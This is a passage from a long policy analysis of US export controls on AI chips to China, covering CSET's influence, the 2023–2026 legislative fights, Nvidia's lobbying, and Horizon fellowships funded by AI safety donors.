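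The rules did much of what CSET had proposed on chipmaking tools, and Japan and the Netherlands agreed to follow within four months. But they also restricted AI chips in the way Khan had warned against, most likely because officials had stopped believing they could separate civilian buyers from military ones. Under its policy of military-civil fusion, Beijing makes sure that its armed forces can draw on the best commercial technology. In 2015, according to CSIS, the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres, but the centres bought them through shell companies and went on building some of the world's leading supercomputers. A rule that depends on knowing the customer could be evaded in the same way.

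The limits on tools also make the chip ban look less like a break with CSET. When news of the letters to Nvidia got out in September, critics made the same argument Flynn had made in 2020, that a ban would hand Nvidia's customers to Chinese chip designers. CSIS thought the objection sound but limited, and the October rules addressed it by making it much harder for those designers to get their chips manufactured. Flynn had wanted the limits on tools to come first, but the administration imposed them at the same time as the chip ban.

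### Motives on the record

The official reason for the export controls was military. Allen has pointed to procurement records that show Chinese military projects, including work on nuclear weapons, using American chips. When he interviewed Buchanan for CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), Buchanan gave the same reason. Buchanan recalled that a small group, including himself, Chhabra and McGuire, saw how much computing power mattered to AI and how strong America's position was. They did not want to sell China chips that it would use to modernise its military.

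Allen then pressed Buchanan on whether more general and powerful AI systems had also been on his mind in 2022, since officials must put certain justifications in a rule but needn't list all their reasons. Buchanan declined to speak for his colleagues. He said he had been convinced of the importance of AI and computing power since before he joined the government, and that the military facts were "kind of all you need". This is good evidence that some of the officials who wrote the controls were thinking about frontier AI before ChatGPT made it famous. But Buchanan was talking about AI as a source of national power, and he did not say that the controls were meant to buy time for safety research or prevent a loss of human control.

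The technical threshold fits his account. Officials covered only chips that exchange data very quickly, which exempted the powerful processors in game consoles and restricted the ones that developers link together by the thousand. Those chips are used to train large AI models but also to simulate nuclear weapons, so we can't infer from the threshold which use worried officials more.

Human rights were prominent in the CSET papers, and CSIS lists them, along with corporate espionage and forced technology transfers, among the long-standing American grievances in the background to the decision. But a general ban goes much further than keeping surveillance equipment from the police in Xinjiang, so human rights can't explain its breadth. Rivalry over technology explains more of it. Sullivan's speech was about the size of America's lead, in clean energy and biotechnology as well as computing.

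People still disagree about how far that rivalry went. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Biden's officials as seeking "competitive coexistence" with China rather than dominance. CSIS described the policy as strangling large parts of China's technology industry "with an intent to kill". Dean Ball, who helped write the second Trump administration's AI plan, told The Wire China that the military rationale was a "nice lie" and that the controls were about economic competition, since the Chinese army would get the AI it wanted either way. Ball had no part in the 2022 decision, and the procurement records are evidence against his claim. But his argument does raise a real difficulty, because a military needs far fewer chips than a whole economy, and a ban on all sales falls mostly on ordinary companies.

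### Which officials had ties to AI safety

Matheny had the strongest ties to AI safety advocates. He had earlier been affiliated with the Future of Humanity Institute, and his concern about dangerous technology was one of Open Philanthropy's main reasons for funding CSET. But he left the White House in mid-2022 to run RAND, before the export controls came out, and according to published accounts he played a smaller part in drafting them than Chhabra did.

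Khan's connection to the movement is also well documented. He trained in physics and worked in intellectual property law. With Fischer, Leung and others, he co-wrote *AI Policy Levers* (2021), a review of the US government's powers over AI published by the Future of Humanity Institute. The acknowledgements include Matheny, Toner, Flynn and Luke Muehlhauser, who had investigated the CSET grant for Open Philanthropy. Flynn was even closer to the movement than Khan, but he never joined the administration.

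The case is much weaker for the others. Buchanan had come to AI through cybersecurity, Chhabra through China policy and McGuire through the commission. Chhabra later went to work for Anthropic, which is some evidence of his views by then but little evidence of what he believed in 2021. Sullivan, Raimondo and Biden, who had the power to approve or stop the rules, had no known connection with the movement when they took office.

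### Did CSET steer the policy?

*Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, an article in the socialist magazine Jacobin, describes the think tank CSET as aligned with effective altruism and says the October 2022 export controls gave "every indication of being carefully directed" by it. According to the article, former CSET staff held senior White House posts and had long argued for using export rules to slow Chinese AI. CSET's defenders, many of them effective altruists, reply that it was known in its early years for caution, and that it corrected inflated fears of Chinese AI because such fears make an arms race more likely.

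The publications support the defenders on the facts. Khan and Flynn found that almost all of China's chipmaking capacity was more than a decade behind the leaders, and that the country had little chance of building a complete domestic equipment industry in the foreseeable future. Flynn noted that the United States had historically invested more in AI than China had, and described leadership in AI as "America's to lose". But he also warned of serious security risks if democracies lost their lead, and he and Khan treated China's weakness as an opportunity that would disappear if Washington waited. CSET's publications corrected exaggerated fears of China while still recommending hostile measures against it.

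Jacobin is right that CSET's influence was large. CSET's former staff had worked out the supply chain, the legal options and the likely costs before they took office, and no other group in the White House had as detailed a plan. But Jacobin's phrase "carefully directed" is too strong. CSET had no power over people who had left it, its published advice was to keep selling chips to Chinese civilians, and the Pentagon and Congress had their own reasons for wanting broader controls. The label "effective altruist" also fits Matheny far better than it fits Chhabra, who did more than anyone else to get the rules through the government.

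## The campaign to keep and tighten chip controls since 2023

The October 2022 rules left China several ways to get advanced computing power. Nvidia designed weaker chips it could still sell there, smugglers brought in banned ones, and Chinese companies rented chips in foreign data centres. Since 2023 safety advocates have campaigned to close these gaps, usually alongside China hawks with little interest in AI safety. The Biden administration closed several of them, but the second Trump administration reopened part of the trade. By early December 2026, after a scandal at Nvidia, Congress was close to passing much stricter limits.

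### What safety groups asked for

Think tanks did most of the technical work. RAND, the Institute for Progress and the smaller Institute for AI Policy and Strategy have all received money from Open Philanthropy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group led by the former congressman Brad Carson, lobbied Congress.

Advocates also asked for a way to find out where chips go after they leave the factory. In *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed a fairly cheap test. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. Since the signal has to travel both ways, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 km away. A chip in Malaysia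 could pass this test with a server in Singapore, but a chip in Beijing could not. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip is far away, because networks are often slow, and the test fails if smugglers can extract the key.

*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, considered chips that would enforce limits themselves. One design lets a chip exchange data quickly only with a small, fixed group of others, so a buyer could run AI models but couldn't link thousands of chips to train a large one. Another stops the chip after a certain amount of work until its owner obtains a new licence.

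Safety advocates also hope tools like these could help verify an international agreement. If the United States and China agreed to limit the training of dangerous models, inspectors would need to know who had large numbers of chips and how they were using them. That is easier while a few companies make nearly all the best chips. But American tracking tools would cover only American chips, so controls that push China to build its own could make a treaty harder to verify.

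Some people who work on export controls add that China will agree to a mutual pause only if it is losing the race, so giving it more chips first would give up America's leverage. The lawyer Peter Salib makes a related argument in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026). He argues that Beijing won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and proposes that Washington threaten to hold China back, then drop the threat in exchange for a deal in which both countries slow down. If he is right, Washington can't have both a treaty and a permanent lead. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that controls on hardware alone won't stop China from developing advanced AI.

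Not everyone in effective altruism supports the controls. On the movement's main forum, a user called alesziegler asked whether easing them was good or bad for humanity, and wrote that the arguments for "very bad" didn't make sense, even though the user respected the judgment of the people making them.

### From the 2023 update to the diffusion rule

Nvidia responded to the 2022 rules with the A800 and H800, which were nearly as powerful as its best chips but exchanged data just slowly enough to escape the ban. DeepSeek later reported using about 2,000 H800s to train V3, the base for the model that made it famous.

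In October 2023 the Commerce Department banned both chips and extended the rules to the overseas facilities of Chinese companies. Commerce had wanted to let Nvidia sell something "basically equivalent" to the A800, according to The Wire China, but the other three agencies involved and the White House overruled it. Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, to meet the new limits. In December 2024 Commerce restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to fetch data quickly, and extended American jurisdiction over chipmaking tools built abroad.

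Safety groups supplied research, but much of the public pressure came from Republicans in Congress, who accused Commerce of putting companies' profits before national security. Jake Sullivan had promised a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies. Triolo argues in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that the controls have gradually expanded to cover much of the semiconductor and computing industry.

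The biggest expansion of the controls came in January 2025, a week before Biden left office. Officials feared that China was getting chips through countries such as the United Arab Emirates, so they issued the AI diffusion rule, which applied worldwide. Eighteen close allies could buy chips freely, most other countries faced limits on how many they could import, and China and other countries under American arms embargoes still could not buy them. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models.

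Nvidia called the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule a "regulatory morass", while Anthropic wanted it to be stricter. In *Securing America's Compute Advantage* (2025), Anthropic asked the government to reduce the number of chips that buyers in the rule's middle group of countries could get without a licence, and to spend more on enforcement. The paper also described smugglers hiding chips in fake baby bumps and among live lobsters, which Nvidia dismissed as "tall tales". The Trump administration sided with Nvidia and withdrew the rule in May 2025, before most of it took effect.

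### The case for selling

The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in the spring of 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then lobbied the president in person. In July the administration reversed the ban, and it later agreed to take 15% of the revenue from the sales. Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term protested in a letter that the decision endangered America's military and economic edge in AI, as Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) recounts.

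Huang and David Sacks both wanted China to depend on American chips. Every sale that Washington forbids leaves a customer for Huawei, which can use the income to improve its chips and then compete with Nvidia in other countries. Chinese developers who write software for Nvidia's chips have a reason to keep buying them. An Nvidia spokesperson also told The Wire China that the company's ordinary sales pose no more of a threat than sales of jetliners and pickup trucks.

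The weakness of this argument is that Beijing can see what Washington is trying to do. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that America wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. Chinese officials quickly told companies not to buy the H20, and a few weeks later, according to Phenomenal World, the country's internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips. A government this determined to be self-sufficient won't let Nvidia keep the market for long. But if Beijing turns the chips away, allowing their sale does less harm than the hawks fear.

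The controls also do not seem to have crippled Nvidia. China's share of its revenue fell from 21% in 2022 to 13% in 2024, but its sales there almost tripled because the whole company grew so quickly.

In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. The government would consider each application separately, take 25% of the price, and limit exports to China to half the number sold to American customers. Sullivan called the decision "nuts". The Institute for Progress projected that direct sales of advanced chips would remove most of America's advantage in new computing power.

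By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to a House committee report described in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The approved buyers included Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, all of which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military. But Nvidia said its shipments were limited, and by November it had stopped them.

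### Congress and the scandal at Nvidia

Congress has generally wanted tighter controls than Trump. In 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies offer their advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the act's sponsor, the Republican senator Jim Banks, campaigned for it. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and negotiators dropped it from the annual defence bill.

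The defence bill is a good vehicle for chip controls because Congress passes one every year. In July 2026 senators moved to add three more measures to it, whose contents Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes:

- **The AI OVERWATCH Act** would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell series, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. It would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and it also covers remote access.
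- **The Chip Security Act** would tell the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- **The MATCH Act** would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to bring their own rules into line.

The Chinese embassy accused Washington of "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). In September, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported that Nvidia and AMD had lobbied the White House to remove or soften the provisions. That month, Senate Democrats made chip controls an issue during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026).

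In November, Huang stepped down amid allegations of an affair with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power to Chinese firms. American authorities were already investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted restricted Nvidia chips to China. Within days the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access, requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply substantial computing power to Chinese companies. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal.

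The idea had already appeared in a bipartisan bill, the Remote Access Security Act. According to American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls*, lawmakers wrote that bill after reports that Chinese companies were using restricted chips through the cloud. Safety groups had helped keep the problem on the agenda, but the scandal explains the timing much better than their campaign does.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the new rule that no further restrictions were necessary, but many in Congress disagreed. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, written for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, Scissors and Wong (2026) urged lawmakers to close the remaining loopholes. Huang returned as chief executive after Trump vouched for him. Nash (2026) reports in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that this increased demand for tougher limits.

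On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). He was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed to add the measures to the defence bill, which both chambers still had to pass. At a hearing the same day, Banks reminded Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million opposing his earlier bill, and asked, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Nvidia had announced that week that customers renting out its chips abroad would have to install software that can track the chips for government audits.

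The three bills include much of what safety groups had asked for, but their sponsors talk about winning the AI race. Banks said the victor in that race "will determine the future of global military superiority". WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reports that his bill would order the Commerce Department to write an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". None of the main provisions requires American companies to use their lead for safety.

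### How well the controls have worked

David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites estimates that put American chip output in 2026 at about 6.89 million, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's B300, and Huawei's at 62,000 to 160,000. The American figure is 43 to 111 times Huawei's. America's lead in existing computing power is smaller, about ninefold by Avi Parrack's estimate, partly because China has bought, smuggled and rented foreign chips.

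Even if an H200 is worth only a quarter of a B300, the 879,868 approved H200s would equal about 220,000 B300s, more than the highest estimate of Huawei's production for the whole year.

Feith notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have all called limited access to advanced chips a major constraint. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses remote access to advanced chips entirely, according to unnamed sources quoted by The Business Times in November 2026. These complaints fit the production figures, though companies may exaggerate their difficulties to win subsidies or sympathy.

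The gap between the models is much smaller. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that in early December the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the best closed models released by then. Lohn (2026) told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that Chinese companies have taken the lead among models that anyone can download. Even large American companies use these models, because they can run them on their own servers instead of sending sensitive data to OpenAI or Anthropic. The Chinese company Zhipu built its GLM-5 model entirely on Chinese chips.

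Several factors could explain why such a large gap in computing power produces such a small gap in models. Chinese developers can read published research and train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. The best American laboratories keep their strongest models private, so a comparison of public models understates their lead. Computing power also determines how many customers a company can serve and how many experiments it can run, which a test of its best model doesn't measure. Still, three months is very little time to solve a serious safety problem. If that is all the controls provide, they do less for safety than their supporters hoped, although the lead might be even smaller without them.

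China gets some of its AI chips through smuggling. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, gave a middle estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, within a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Huang used to say there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". When Samuel Hammond, an economist at a right-leaning think tank, published a report on smuggling in 2025, Nvidia contacted him within an hour to ask for a meeting and told him the same thing. At the Senate hearing in December 2026, Huang acknowledged that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China.

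Some critics think better enforcement would make little difference in the end. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, argue that export controls can't stop the spread of frontier AI. A Chinese engineer made a similar case in a widely shared reply to Amodei, which appears in Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*. They are probably right in the long run, but the safety argument for controls requires only that they delay the spread at the right time.

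### Are export controls AI safety?

Zilan Qian's essay *Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls "AI Safety"* argues that Americans who equate export controls with AI safety damage the cause of safety in China and elsewhere. She describes American researchers who tell Chinese colleagues about their work on export controls and assume they will support it. She quotes the saying "your butt decides your head", which means that people's views depend on their position.

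Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a reply by someone who works on the controls, accepts most of her examples but rejects her conclusion. The researchers she describes reason that everyone wants to avoid extinction and that the spread of powerful AI makes it more likely, so everyone should welcome limits on chips, but they forget to ask who will still have the chips. A Chinese researcher can agree that fewer countries should control powerful AI without agreeing that America should be one of them and China should not. The reply argues that this makes export controls political, but that they can still reduce the risk.

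Silicon Ranch compares the controls to nuclear non-proliferation. Countries can stop the spread of weapons while sharing advice on reactor safety. Different organisations can do each job, with RAND working on controls and METR talking to Chinese companies. The comparison is somewhat too favourable to the chip controls, because most countries without nuclear weapons signed a treaty giving them up in exchange for civilian technology and a promise of disarmament talks, whereas China has made no such agreement.

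The reply also calls it condescending to assume that China will take no precautions unless the West teaches it to. According to Lawfare, China already requires developers to test generative AI for 31 listed safety risks before release, although these tests cover content safety, which is a different concern from loss of human control.

Qian's objection is strongest on a point the reply concedes. Silicon Ranch admits that the safety reasons for holding back China's current models are "not immediately clear", since those models seem far from dangerous. It suggests that America stop selling chips to China but give Chinese companies broad access to computing power through the cloud, with checks for dangerous uses. This makes sense as a safety policy, because a cloud provider can watch for those uses and cut off a customer, while nobody can recall a chip after it is sold. Washington has done nearly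 the opposite, approving hundreds of thousands of chips for Chinese companies and then restricting their remote access.

The case for strict chip controls may depend on how soon much more powerful AI arrives. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026) takes this question from an article by Sullivan and Tal Feldman. Strict controls could make sense if superintelligence is close, but if progress levels off, they mostly shut American companies out of the top end of the world's largest chip market and help Chinese chipmakers replace them. The commentary judged that progress had stalled and concluded that Trump was right to relax the rules.

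AI progress did not level off. According to *Emergency Pod* (Schneider 2026), the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June, within days of its release, apparently because someone had found a way around its safeguards. Officials who treat a model as too dangerous for foreigners to use, including Canadians, can't easily argue that the chips for building its successors are ordinary goods. The Brookings commentary's reasoning is better than its forecast, and on the evidence of late 2026 that reasoning favours strict controls. It applies less well to the other reasons for controls, since keeping chips from weapons laboratories or the surveillance police would be worthwhile even if superintelligence never came.

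## Fellows and advisers paid for by AI safety funders

Drafting a chip bill takes technical knowledge that most congressional offices lack. Fewer than 1% of AI PhD graduates go into government, according to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a review written for donors. Since 2022, Open Philanthropy and other funders have paid for specialists to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. At least two of these fellows worked on export controls, and another had a placement in the office of Jim Banks, the senator who introduced the GAIN AI Act. It is much harder to establish whether any of them changed how policymakers in Washington think about China.

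### How a funded placement works

The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs the best-known programme of this kind. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces Horizon's call for 2027 fellows, which is open to people who know AI, biotechnology or another new technology well, whether or not they have worked in policy. Fellows have included engineers, data scientists, historians, lawyers and doctors. Horizon chooses fellows using written questions, interviews, references and a short paid work test.

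The new fellows train part-time from January to March, mostly online, learning how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo. In April and May they look for a host, and nearly all of them find one. They choose which offices to approach, Horizon introduces them and helps them prepare for interviews, and the offices decide whom to take. Junior fellows can only go to think tanks, where they stay for six months. The others stay for a year, and both groups may be able to renew for a second term.

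Horizon pays junior fellows $78,000 a year, fellows $130,000 and senior fellows at least $190,000. It has just added the senior level, for people with about 12 years' experience. The host gets a full-time specialist, pays no salary and directs all of the fellow's work. In 2023, when most fellows earned $105,000, Horizon's co-founder and director, Remco Zwetsloot, told the charity trade newspaper The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he didn't want to attract people who would refuse a government salary afterwards (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023).

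The Washington Examiner and *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) both cite the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 as the law that lets a nonprofit pay people who work in Congress or a federal agency. Congress wrote the act mainly for temporary staff exchanges between federal agencies and outside bodies such as universities and state governments. The House and Senate have their own ethics rules for fellows with outside salaries. A think tank placement needs no special legal arrangement, because one nonprofit can fund a post at another.

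The fellowships paid for by AI safety funders follow an older model. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has sent scientists to Congress for decades, and TechCongress, a newer group, sends technologists. When Open Philanthropy started its own fellowship in 2021, it said the experience would closely resemble those two programmes. Horizon has since given money to both organisations, according to Impala's *HORIZON INSTITUTE FOR PUBLIC SERVICE*.

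### How Horizon began, and who pays for it

Zwetsloot had a doctorate in political science and had worked briefly as a contractor for OpenAI before he helped launch CSET. He led a team there that studied how to find the scientists and engineers the United States would need to lead in AI. He was also recruiting for the think tank, and found it risky to hire people with excellent technical knowledge but no policy experience. It was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He wanted a programme that would train the technical candidates in policy, and Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate it.

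The 2021 application form asked applicants how their "interests and plans align with Open Philanthropy's goals" on the effects of technology on society. The foundation said it was especially keen to support people who shared its focus on the long-term implications of a few technologies, above all AI and biotechnology. It also said that much of the value would come from starting fellows on careers that included time in the US government.

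Open Philanthropy spent $2,869,940 on the first class, which began work in 2022. That is about $191,000 for each of its 15 fellows, including training and administration. Ten went to think tanks and other nonprofits, three to federal agencies and two to the Senate, where one worked for Martin Heinrich and the other for a subcommittee on space and science.

Horizon became a separate nonprofit in 2022, but almost all its money still came from the same source. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave it $11.8 million, almost certainly in 2022, when the grant would have made up about 99% of Horizon's revenue. The Washington Examiner dates the grant to 2023, but Horizon's tax filings, in Siviq's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, show revenue of $11.9 million in 2022 and only $4.4 million in 2023. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy and CSET, was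 one of Horizon's three board members in 2022.

Horizon's funding has become more varied. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists 11 grantmakers from filings for 2022 to 2024, and Good Ventures accounts for about 39% of the recorded total. The next two, the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, pass on money from individual donors, so it is hard to tell who the original donors are. By the end of 2024 Horizon had $20 million in assets, nearly four times what it had spent that year, so it could afford to lose a donor who disliked its fellows' work.

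Horizon reported no lobbying for 2022. It says that it does not screen applicants for ideology and that it refuses money from donors who want to influence particular policies. These rules would stop a donor from ordering a fellow to support a bill, but they do little to stop a funder from gaining influence by helping people who share its concerns get into government. Open Philanthropy openly preferred such people in 2021, and a programme known for its work on AI and biosecurity will probably attract them even if it never asks about their beliefs. Still, some fellows have published essays attacking apocalyptic arguments about AI and opposing burdensome regulation, so the selection and training of fellows do not produce uniform views.

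The Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 fellows by early 2026, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*. Horizon says in its latest call that over 90% of alumni moved into full-time policy or government jobs, including some at the State Department and the Pentagon. It is unclear how much of this is due to the fellowship, because people who apply already want to work in policy, and nobody has published a comparison with similar people whom Horizon turned down. The fellows whom Founders Pledge interviewed did say that the programme had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service.

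### Grants to RAND and the 2023 executive order

Open Philanthropy has given far more to RAND than to Horizon. The first gift on this list came less than a year after Jason Matheny took over RAND, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* cites his record at IARPA, CSET and the White House as a reason for the grant. As with CSET in 2019, the foundation was backing Matheny himself, and it let him decide how to spend most of the money.

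| Date | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | A technology policy training programme and a research fund |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | The same, plus RAND's graduate school and a new centre for China studies |
| 2024 | $2.5 million | Fellowships and research |
| 2024 | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
| 2024 or 2025 | $6 million | RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center |
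| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same uses as in October 2023 |
| September 2025 | $10 million | AI evaluation and testing |

These seven gifts total $42 million. Open Philanthropy lists the two from 2024 and the one for the policy centre. The most recent appears in Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* (2026), which copies the foundation's grant records.

Open Philanthropy classed the October 2023 gift as work on risks from advanced AI, but Matheny put part of it into research on China through the China studies centre. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists the centre again two years later. A safety funder was therefore helping to pay for some of Washington's expertise on China, though such expertise can either calm fears or feed them.

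Matheny told staff at RAND in October 2023 that its analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action", which he expected the following week. President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October. It required developers to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and to share the results of their safety tests. It also directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

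Matheny's remark is good evidence that the White House used RAND's work, but it doesn't show how much of the order's text came from RAND. "Informed" could mean anything from supplying a clause to sending a useful report, and the head of an organisation has good reason to emphasise its successes to his staff. If he was right about both measures, RAND was contributing to tighter limits on China and closer supervision of American developers in the same month. Supporters of a careful lead want that combination, but it gives little help to people who want America to go faster.

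In October 2021 Open Philanthropy gave $2,215,000 to the Institute for Progress, a new think tank, according to the foundation's *Institute for Progress — Policy Research*. It filed the grant under innovation policy, not AI risk, but the institute's estimates of Chinese computing power later became standard evidence for chip controls. In early 2026 the foundation, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, expected its total giving on AI governance to keep growing, according to its *Request for Proposals*.

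### What the fellows did about China

Fellows have had plenty of access to the people who make China policy. Horizon's fellows have worked at the Commerce Department and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. By late 2025, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner. But there is little public evidence that fellows made anyone more inclined to see AI as a race with China.

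Two of Horizon's profiles of its fellows mention export controls. One fellow spent part of her time at the House Foreign Affairs Committee "supporting export controls". The other, a data scientist at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls, studied whether they could reduce risks from combining AI and biotechnology. His subject was much closer to the concerns of safety advocates than to a contest for supremacy, since a terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen would be dangerous whichever country was ahead.

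The most suggestive case is Banks's office, which had a Horizon fellow when it worked with the office of Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, on letters about Nvidia's relationship with China and its alleged use of gaps in the chip rules. Banks then introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025. His office did not respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

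Even if the fellow wrote every word of it, that wouldn't show that Banks got his views on China from the fellow. Horizon's matching process tends to bring together people who already agree. A fellow who cares about export controls will probably approach an office that is working on them, and a senator who wants to restrict Nvidia has good reason to accept someone who understands its chips. The fellow is more likely to affect the details of a bill than the senator's views on China. Those details, such as which chips the bill covers or whether its definitions make technical sense, can determine whether the law works.

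Congressional work is also hard to trace because letters and bills go out under lawmakers' names rather than their staff's. A fellow could have a lot of influence without leaving a public record, so the small number of documented cases is weak evidence that fellows had no effect.

Much of the fellows' work that has been described publicly had nothing to do with competition with China. In the first class, one fellow helped run the health department's programme of free COVID tests and masks, and two others went to the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University. Zwetsloot mentioned fellows who studied how to audit AI tools for equity, technology infrastructure in Africa and biotechnology research in Russia. Among more recent fellows, Brian O'Neil, who had studied biological threats, was to start at the Council on Strategic Risks and then move to the executive branch, according to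 Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O’Neil (’25) Enters the Policy World*. Charlie Mlcek went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee to work on AI policy straight after his first degree, according to Washington and Lee University's *W&L Outcomes*.

Several fellows were close to decisions about regulating American companies. According to a Politico investigation that Lazzaro summarises, the three senators helping Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, with AI legislation in the autumn of 2023 each had a fellow working on AI or a related subject. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed requiring AI developers to have licences, also had a fellow, who had come directly from OpenAI. Critics feared that these fellows would draw Congress's attention to distant catastrophes and away from harms that AI was already causing, which is almost the opposite of the complaint that safety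 advocates pushed Washington into a race.

Fellows have much less power than the former CSET staff in the Biden White House, who could negotiate with other departments. They are temporary advisers who depend on their host for every assignment. Zwetsloot expected many of the benefits to be "nebulous and long-term", coming from a larger supply of people who could answer policymakers' questions. A fellow's best chance to influence China policy may be a permanent job afterwards, and both fellows whose profiles mention export controls received offers to stay in government.

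## The press and congressional backlash of 2023–2024

On 13 October 2023 Politico published "How a Billionaire-Backed Network of AI Advisers Took Over Washington", Brendan Bordelon's investigation of the fellows whose salaries came from Open Philanthropy. Over the next year academics, members of Congress from both parties and, by one account, government scientists complained about the influence of AI safety advocates. These complaints often contradicted one another. Critics on the left thought the advocates were distracting Congress from harms that AI was already causing, while Senator Ted Cruz thought they wanted left-wing regulation that would let China get ahead. Hardly anyone accused them of being too hostile to China, although the evidence for their part in the chip controls was stronger than the evidence for most of the other charges.

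### Politico's reports

Lazzaro wrote in Fortune that Politico had found more than a dozen fellows working in Congress, at think tanks and in agencies that included the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments. Lazzaro was unfair to call their influence covert, because Horizon, which ran the fellowship, named its fellows on its website and had advertised their placements on social media that August. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, cited that website when it reported that Senator Richard Blumenthal's fellow had come from OpenAI. It also gave the story a partisan slant by stressing how much Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had given to Democrats, although two of the senators it listed as hosting fellows were Republicans.

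In December 2023 Politico reported on RAND's part in President Biden's executive order on AI. Cruz later summarised the findings in a letter to RAND, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), writing that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section that requires developers to report on their models. This account is much more specific than Jason Matheny's remark to his staff that RAND's work had "informed" the order.

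A RAND spokesperson said that RAND had only provided initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) quotes another reply, by spokesman Jeffrey Hiday, that RAND exists to research "critical topics of the day" and share the results. RAND and its critics disagree less than they seem to, since a think tank can supply a lot of text that officials then treat as a first suggestion.

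### The House Science Committee's letter

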